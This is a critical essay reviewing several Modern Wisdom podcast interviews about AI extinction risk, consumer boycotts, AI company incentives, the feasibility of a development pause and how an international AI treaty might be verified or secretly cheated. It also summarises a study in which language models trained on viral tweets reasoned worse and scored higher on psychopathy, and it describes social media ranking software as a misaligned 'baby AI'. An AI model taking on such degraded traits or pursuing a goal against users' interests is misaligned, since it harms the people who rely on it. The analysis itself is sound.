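In #1011, Yudkowsky asks listeners to contact their elected representatives and sign up for a march in support of an international treaty to stop AI from becoming more capable. His reasoning, according to a summary of Modern Wisdom's *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (2025), is that many politicians feel able to talk about AI and jobs but not about extinction, and that voters can show them the subject is acceptable. One call won't produce a treaty, but it might make a politician slightly more willing to raise the subject.

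Harris asks for more, and his requests differ a lot in what they could achieve. One is to see *The AI Doc* and bring colleagues or a church group, which takes an evening and the price of a ticket. He argues that people often fail to act because they don't know how many others agree with them. If only one parent bans social media, their child is left out, but parents who know they agree can change the rules together. Harris says that after Australia banned social media for younger teenagers, countries with a quarter of the world's population began moving towards similar bans.

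A film could help if it showed worried people that they were not alone. But Harris's evidence that nearly everyone already agrees about AI is weak. He says everyone he asked at Davos raised a hand to say they didn't want the future AI is heading towards. By his own account, he asks this after he has presented his argument to the audience.

His proposals for laws could do much more. They include making AI companies liable for harm, sharing the profits, refusing legal personhood to AI, restricting chatbots that act like people, and setting international limits on dangerous systems. Most listeners can only ask for such laws, which again takes a phone call or a letter, but the requests are at least specific enough for a legislator to act on.

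Boycotts are easy to join for anyone who can switch to another chatbot. Harris says ChatGPT lost subscribers and Anthropic gained them after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. He thinks boycotts by large companies would have more effect, because AI companies have taken on so much debt. Boycotts might change a company's policy on surveillance, but they would do little to slow the race if customers only moved from one AI company to another.

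Harris also invites listeners to join what he calls the human movement, and says that almost everyone already belongs. Turning a phone's screen grey counts as membership, as does campaigning for a school without smartphones or passing a law on AI. This may encourage people who feel powerless, but it makes the size of the movement meaningless. Someone who turns their screen grey to sleep better may have no opinion about superintelligence, and no politician will know they have done it.

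### Why AI is harder to give up than social media

Williamson noticed that Harris never asks people to delete their AI accounts. Williamson found it easy to keep social media off his main phone, but said he would need ChatGPT because it was so useful. Harris agreed that AI didn't feel harmful at present and said he wasn't asking anyone to quit. He wanted people to use it carefully and in limited ways, and worried about students who let it do their thinking.

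A further difference, which neither man spelled out, is that someone who quits social media gets much of the benefit personally, in time and perhaps in sleep, while someone who quits ChatGPT loses a useful tool and is just as exposed to whatever the AI companies build next. Judging from the context, it was Williamson who then concluded, rightly, that any limit has to come from above, because users enjoy the product, companies make money from it and countries want to keep up with their rivals.

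Harris's comparison works better as an explanation of misaligned goals than as a forecast. He calls the software that chooses social media posts a "baby AI". Its goal was to hold people's attention, and it promoted conflict because conflict did that, not out of hatred for its users. This is easier to picture than a machine that makes paperclips. The comparison is weaker as a forecast partly because researchers still disagree about how much social media caused the anxiety and falling test scores Harris blames on it.

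### The brain rot study and the second phone

Williamson himself linked AI to social media by citing the study whose findings he said scientists had "just proved". He said researchers had fed language models months' worth of viral Twitter posts. According to him, the models' reasoning fell by 23% and their long-term memory by 30%, their narcissism and psychopathy rose, and the damage was permanent.

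The study is real, but its results are narrower than Williamson suggests. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, gave four small models extra training on tweets. Each set of tweets held about 1.2 million tokens (words or parts of words), roughly the length of ten novels. In the main comparison, one version of each model learned from short, popular tweets and another from long tweets that nobody had liked or shared. One of the models, Llama 3 8B, scored 57.2 on a set of science questions after training on the popular tweets and 72.1 after training on the others. On a test of handling long texts, it scored 52.3 and 83.7. These differences are large, but they don't match Williamson's percentages.

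The amount of junk mattered too. When only a fifth of the training text was junk, the reasoning score barely fell, to 71.2. The personality results were messier. Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on the popular tweets. Training instead on the long, unpopular tweets, which weren't supposed to be junk, raised it to 39.7, about half as large an increase.

The model's most common reasoning failure was answering without working through the problem. More training on clean data repaired some of the damage, but the best result still fell 17.3 points short of the original model on the science questions. Xing and colleagues tested only modest amounts of such training, so calling the damage "permanent" is too strong. They call their work a pilot study and limit its conclusions to these models and this source of text. The study isn't evidence that scrolling does the same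 thing to people.

Yet Williamson moved from the study to his own habits within a few sentences. He said he had resolved to spend less time on social media and had bought a second phone for those apps, which he calls the "cocaine phone". He uses the other, the "kale phone", for messages. He thought his sleep, attention and writing had improved. Harris later listed a second phone of this kind as part of the human movement.

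### AI as a self-improvement problem

Williamson also asks how people can use AI without becoming worse at thinking. Episode #979 has chapters on whether AI makes people's thoughts more alike and on the best way to use it. Patel advised asking a model to teach like Socrates, with questions that lead the student to the answer. He also recommended spaced repetition, which means reviewing facts at growing intervals, because he thought people still needed to remember things. The advice is sensible and costs almost nothing, but it helps with learning and doesn't affect what AI companies build.

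Harris encourages the same approach by appealing to wisdom, and three times he reminds Williamson that the podcast is called *Modern Wisdom*. But he uses the word in two senses. When Williamson asks why wisdom can't be programmed, Harris says that in some ways it can, such as by a rule against autoplaying videos. Later, wisdom means becoming "the wisest and most mature version of ourselves". It is hard to say what anyone should do differently to achieve that, whereas a government can enforce a rule about videos.

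The advertisements make the mixture stranger. Just after Harris says that AI is undermining society faster than anyone can plan for, Williamson recommends a mattress cover that heats and cools each side of the bed. An advertisement for an electrolyte drink comes just before his question about the Alibaba incident. The other two are for a supplement for ageing muscles and a programme of blood tests that costs $365 a year. Williamson also tells Harris that OpenAI is a partner on the show. Podcasts need advertisers, and perhaps nobody chose these positions for effect. Still, all four products are sold as solutions to personal problems, and no product could protect one household from a superintelligence.

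There is a good case for Williamson's approach. Many of his listeners come for advice on sleep or relationships and might never choose a programme about AI policy. But they know what it is like to lose an evening to a phone, so they can imagine a more powerful system that pursues the wrong goal. A small practical step may also stop them from giving up on the subject.

But a listener who buys a second phone and asks ChatGPT for Socratic questions could feel that they had responded to the danger when they had done nothing about it. AI is becoming a self-improvement product. *Foyle's Shortform* collects quotations from #1011 in which the people dancing towards Yudkowsky's cliff are delighted with "this personal coach in my pocket". A self-improvement podcast probably has many such people in its audience.

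Foyle, a LessWrong poster, thought the interview was Yudkowsky's best explanation of the dangers and praised Williamson for keeping him on track. But Foyle already knew Yudkowsky's work well enough to make that comparison. Learning whether the episodes lead newcomers to call a politician or only buy another phone would require questioning them before they listened and again some months later.

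## Can the AI companies be trusted, and could a pause work?

Yudkowsky doesn't expect the companies building AI to stop on their own once it becomes too dangerous. In #1011, he compares their leaders with the people who sold leaded petrol and cigarettes.

### Leaded petrol and cigarettes

Yudkowsky is struck by how little the sellers gained compared with the damage they did. Lead in petrol harmed millions of developing brains and gave drivers slightly more efficient fuel. According to the timestamped summary of Modern Wisdom, he thinks the people responsible convinced themselves they were doing no harm, which allowed them to oppose regulation. He sees a similar risk in Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who once warned that AI might end the world. Yudkowsky says Altman, who now has enormous wealth and importance at stake, has played the danger down to mass unemployment.

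The history fits petrol better than cigarettes. Thomas Midgley, the engineer who developed leaded petrol, washed his hands in the additive at a press conference in 1924 to show that it was safe, although lead had already made him ill. He may have believed this, but it is harder to say the same of the tobacco executives. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) describes their meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, where they decided to respond to the scientific findings by asking for more research. In 2006 an American federal judge ruled that the companies had knowingly deceived the public for decades.

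The difference matters for AI because better evidence might persuade someone who has fooled himself. A liar already has that evidence, and only an outsider with the power to demand documents is likely to obtain it from him.

AI companies also talk about danger in a way that cigarette companies never did. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Kayser-Bril argues that this too is a strategy, and that the industry fills the debate with possible future risks, whereas older industries spread doubt about present ones. If he is right, a company's warnings are no better evidence of good faith than denials would be.

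The tobacco comparison is a good reason not to rely on a company leader's sincerity, but it can't show that AI is dangerous. Scientists could count the smokers who died of lung cancer, while nobody has yet observed a superintelligence.

### Is Anthropic any different?

In #1079, Williamson tells Harris that Anthropic, the company with the best reputation for safety, has exactly the same incentives as everybody else, because it needs computing power and has to train its models as fast as it can. He calls the company's talk of safety "window dressing on the top of a burning house", according to the transcript published by The Singju Post.

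He supports this by saying that the blogger Scott Alexander thinks Anthropic is much more likely than any other AI company to be the Antichrist, because the Antichrist would pretend to be on the people's side. The remark probably comes from Astral Codex Ten's *My Antichrist Lecture* (2025), a humorous talk that Alexander first gave at a forecasting conference. In it, he matches Anthropic with the seven-headed Beast of the Book of Revelation because the company has seven co-founders, and he finds blasphemy in all seven of their names. Tom Brown, for example, becomes "dark twin". But Alexander names the investor Marc Andreessen as the Antichrist, because the name of his firm, A16Z, runs from the first letter of the alphabet to the last, like Christ's title of Alpha and Omega.

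Alexander does say that Anthropic's emphasis on ethics makes it an unlikely Beast, and that its experiments in turning AIs evil could go wrong. But he was writing a parody, and Williamson turns it into a serious charge of hypocrisy. Williamson could have made that charge without relying on Alexander.

Harris agrees with most of it. He compares Anthropic to Volvo, which people think of as the maker of safe cars, and says it would be dangerous to believe that everything would be fine if Anthropic won the race. Earlier in the interview, he gave the other side, saying that if Anthropic released weaker models than its rivals, or released them later, it would lose users, investors and its place in government policy discussions. Anthropic defends its existence in much the same way, arguing that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have careful developers at the frontier than to leave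 it to careless ones.

That argument is reasonable if AI is coming anyway, but a strong new competitor also makes the others hurry, and every company can make the same argument about itself. A company's actions when safety conflicts with its interests are better evidence, and here Anthropic's record is mixed. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* accuses it of lobbying against regulation and of mostly failing to support SB-1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for the largest models. Anthropic did ask for changes that weakened the bill. It then told the governor that the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and in 2025 it endorsed a milder law. Anthropic seems to want some regulation but to prefer that it not be too strict.

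Harris's comparison with Volvo suggests a better way to judge the companies. Independent organisations crash-test Volvos and publish the results, so buyers don't have to trust the advertisements. Harris similarly says the limits have to come from "outside and above the companies".

### OpenAI's partnership with the show

Near the end of the same interview, Williamson mentions that "OpenAI is a partner on this show" and that he has spoken to Altman twice. Harris has been saying that Mark Zuckerberg could have called the social media companies together in 2013 to agree on rules, and Williamson replies that people in such a race have no time to spare. As an example, he says both of his calls with Altman were very short, presumably because every second on the phone costs OpenAI a fortune.

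Neither man explains what the partnership involves. None of the episode's four advertisements is for OpenAI. But in one of them, according to StationLM's transcript, Williamson says he "partnered with" the company that sells the blood tests, so he may mean that OpenAI is another sponsor.

There is no evidence that the arrangement affected his questions. He lets Harris criticise Altman at length, including for comparing the energy data centres use with the energy it takes to raise a human. Still, Williamson had attacked Anthropic well before he mentioned that OpenAI, one of its main rivals, was a partner. Listeners could have judged the attack better if he had disclosed the partnership first and said whether OpenAI was paying him.

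### What if training keeps getting cheaper?

A pause, meaning an agreed or imposed halt to developing more capable AI models, would deal with the problem of incentives by stopping every company at once. But Williamson suggests that a processor the size of a room might one day be enough to produce AGI, in which case researchers could carry on in secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a strong model with far less computing power than its American rivals had used, and developers can use a large model to train much smaller copies.

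He contrasts this with biology, where he says that anyone who tries to make smallpox sets off an alarm and "some guys in boots" kick the door down. The actual controls are weaker than he describes. Many companies that sell DNA check their orders, but these checks are largely voluntary. In 2018, Canadian scientists reported rebuilding horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA.

Harris doesn't really answer. He says humanity will keep inventing dangerous technologies and needs the wisdom to handle them. He concedes only later that training needs large clusters of chips "right now" and that this may change.

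*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about six each year. If that continued, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take fewer than 500 in three years, which would fit in Williamson's room, and about 13 in five. American lawmakers have used a threshold of 10^26 training operations to decide which models are large enough to regulate, and that fixed number could become outdated just as fast.

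A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten makes a related point about a treaty on data centres. A ban on new giant training runs would not have stopped the first reasoning models, because developers made them mostly by further training existing models, which took relatively little computing power.

But a pause would also slow down the discovery of better algorithms, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. So controls on data centres could gain several years, though probably not decades, and they would work best if governments introduced them before there were methods that needed little computing power.

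### Survival under a totalitarian government

If anybody could build a dangerous AI at home, a government would have to watch everybody. Williamson therefore asks whether a totalitarian world would be acceptable if survival required it. Harris recognises this problem as Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis.

Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, with good and bad effects. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons could have been one. They require rare material and a large industry, but nobody knew that in advance. Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have made them by heating sand in a microwave. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make it extremely likely that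 civilisation will be devastated, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and at getting countries to cooperate.

Harris, who wouldn't choose between mass destruction and Big Brother, fears that AI would make a police state almost impossible to resist, because it could read every message and pick out the government's opponents. Williamson is also pessimistic, saying governments almost never give power back, which he calls a ratchet. That is a little too strong. During the Second World War, Britain postponed elections, rationed food and made everyone carry an identity card, and it later reversed all three. But Britain still had a parliament and courts, so the example supports Harris's reply that any new power needs checks from the start.

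Harris could have given a better answer, because Bostrom's two remedies suit different dangers. Mass surveillance is a response to weapons that anyone can make. When only a few governments and companies can make them, they have to reach an agreement and inspect one another, but nobody needs to watch ordinary people. Only a few can still make frontier AI, so inspectors would have to visit chip factories and data centres. Harris later makes much the same point when he asks whether anyone would call the International Atomic Energy Agency totalitarian.

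The danger of concentrated power remains, since whoever decides which training runs to allow would have great influence over the world's most valuable industry. But the longer governments wait, the more people they would have to watch, so anyone who fears a surveillance state has a reason to want limits early.

### How would anyone catch a cheat?

Williamson then asks how anyone would know if a country had signed a moratorium to slow its rivals while secretly carrying on itself. Harris admits this is extremely hard. He recalls an interview in which Robert Oppenheimer, who led the making of the atomic bomb, said it was too late to stop nuclear weapons spreading, and that governments should have acted the day after the first test. Oppenheimer did say this, in 1965. Three years later, countries began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Harris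 credits this limited spread to inspectors, satellites and seismic stations, which detect underground explosions.

The comparison overlooks that training a forbidden model is harder to detect than a nuclear test, which shakes the ground. From outside, a data centre training such a model looks much like one answering users' questions. Williamson suggests looking for heat and electricity use, which would help to find a secret data centre but wouldn't reveal what its chips were doing.

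Harris mentions a RAND paper on the subject without giving its title. His description fits *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, which covers rules for AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips. It describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. Anyone trying to cheat would have to get around several at once. Baker and colleagues conclude that countries could eventually verify such an agreement, but that many of the tools don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested. Harris presents the paper fairly when he says verification would take "extraordinary investments".

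The job is easier because advanced chips have so few suppliers. Harris lists the countries that matter as Denmark, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. He presumably means the Netherlands rather than Denmark, because the Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips. Governments could track most new chips from the factory onwards, although they have already lost track of some older ones.

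On Astral Codex Ten, one reader predicts that both America and China would sign a treaty and build hidden data centres, and another replies that each side's spies would probably find them. Soviet history gives some support to both predictions. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history. Western governments learned how big it was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. Taking 17 years to discover a secret AI programme would be far too long, so a treaty without inspections could be worse than none for the countries that obeyed it.

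### Would Harris stop everything?

Harris would let the people building AI decide whether to pause, and he says they would prefer to. That is odd, because he has just spent two hours arguing that their incentives distort their judgment. They also don't all agree with him. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, told *Wired* in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving.

Harris's answer makes more sense if we suppose that each company would like everyone to slow down, but would rather race than be the only one to slow down. Each will then race, although all of them would prefer that none of them did. A binding agreement would give them what they already wanted. Harris compares it to laws against theft and murder, which everyone accepts because everyone else has to obey them too.

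Williamson says only that the pause would let safety research catch up, and doesn't ask how long it should last or what would end it. Yudkowsky has said that researchers are too far behind to catch up during a six-month moratorium, according to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*. If he is right about how hard alignment is, the pause might have to last for decades, and it would be much harder to ask people to give up AI's benefits for that long.

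Those benefits could be large. If more capable models would find cures sooner, some people who could have lived will die during a pause. People would keep the models they already use, and Harris points out that narrower systems can solve many problems, so the loss is smaller than it first sounds. But there would still be some loss, and how much is worth accepting depends on how likely the catastrophe is, which the experts disagree about.

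### What the Cold War shows

Harris's main reply to people who think America and China will never cooperate is that enemies have done it before. His examples are weaker in detail than he makes them sound:

| Harris's example | What happened |
|---|---|
| America and the Soviet Union worked together on smallpox vaccines | True. The Soviet Union proposed the global eradication campaign in 1958 and gave large amounts of vaccine, and an American led the campaign from 1967. The Soviet Union also turned smallpox into a weapon. |
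| India and Pakistan signed the Indus Waters Treaty during a shooting war | They signed it in 1960, between their wars of 1947–48 and 1965. It survived several later conflicts, but India suspended it in 2025. |
| The first arms control talks followed *The Day After* | America and the Soviet Union began talks on limiting nuclear weapons in 1969. The film came out in 1983. |
| President Xi asked to discuss keeping AI out of nuclear command | Xi and President Biden did agree in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. American officials had publicly urged China to make that promise six months earlier. |

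The film may have had some influence. President Reagan wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed", and in 1987 he signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles. It let each side station inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. The treaty is a better precedent for an AI agreement than any of Harris's four, because it required rivals to give up something they valued and let each other verify that they had.

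Yudkowsky also argues in #1011 that the world avoided nuclear war during the Cold War because leaders understood that they themselves would die in it, which hadn't been true of earlier wars. He wants the leaders of America and China to see superintelligence in the same way and agree to stop making AI more capable.

But the superpowers avoided using nuclear weapons while building tens of thousands of them. Yudkowsky argues that building a superintelligence would itself kill everyone, so his treaty has to stop countries from building one at all. AI could also bring benefits that nuclear war couldn't, such as a cure for cancer, and it gets more useful with every step. A leader who isn't convinced by Yudkowsky will therefore see a treaty as giving up something valuable. His comparison with cigarettes suggests that people with a lot to gain are also hard to convince.

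He also has to say what happens to a country that refuses. In the TED talk, he said countries should be willing to risk a shooting conflict to destroy an unmonitored data centre. That follows if he is right that the alternative is extinction, but if he is wrong, his policy could start a war between nuclear powers over a danger that didn't exist.

### Can governments move fast enough?

Williamson doubts that governments can keep up, and notes that it took about a century for people to accept that the Earth goes round the Sun. Harris wants "self-improving governance", in which AI finds outdated laws and helps to rewrite them, and online votes show where the public agrees. This might help with red tape, but it would do less for a treaty. Drafting is seldom the slow part, and governments take years to agree because they want different things.

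Governments can move quickly after a fright. American and Soviet negotiators had been discussing a ban on nuclear tests since 1958. The Cuban missile crisis came in October 1962, and by the following August the two countries had set up a hotline and signed a ban on all but underground tests, which they left out because they couldn't agree on inspections. Harris hopes a film can cause a similar fright before a crisis happens.
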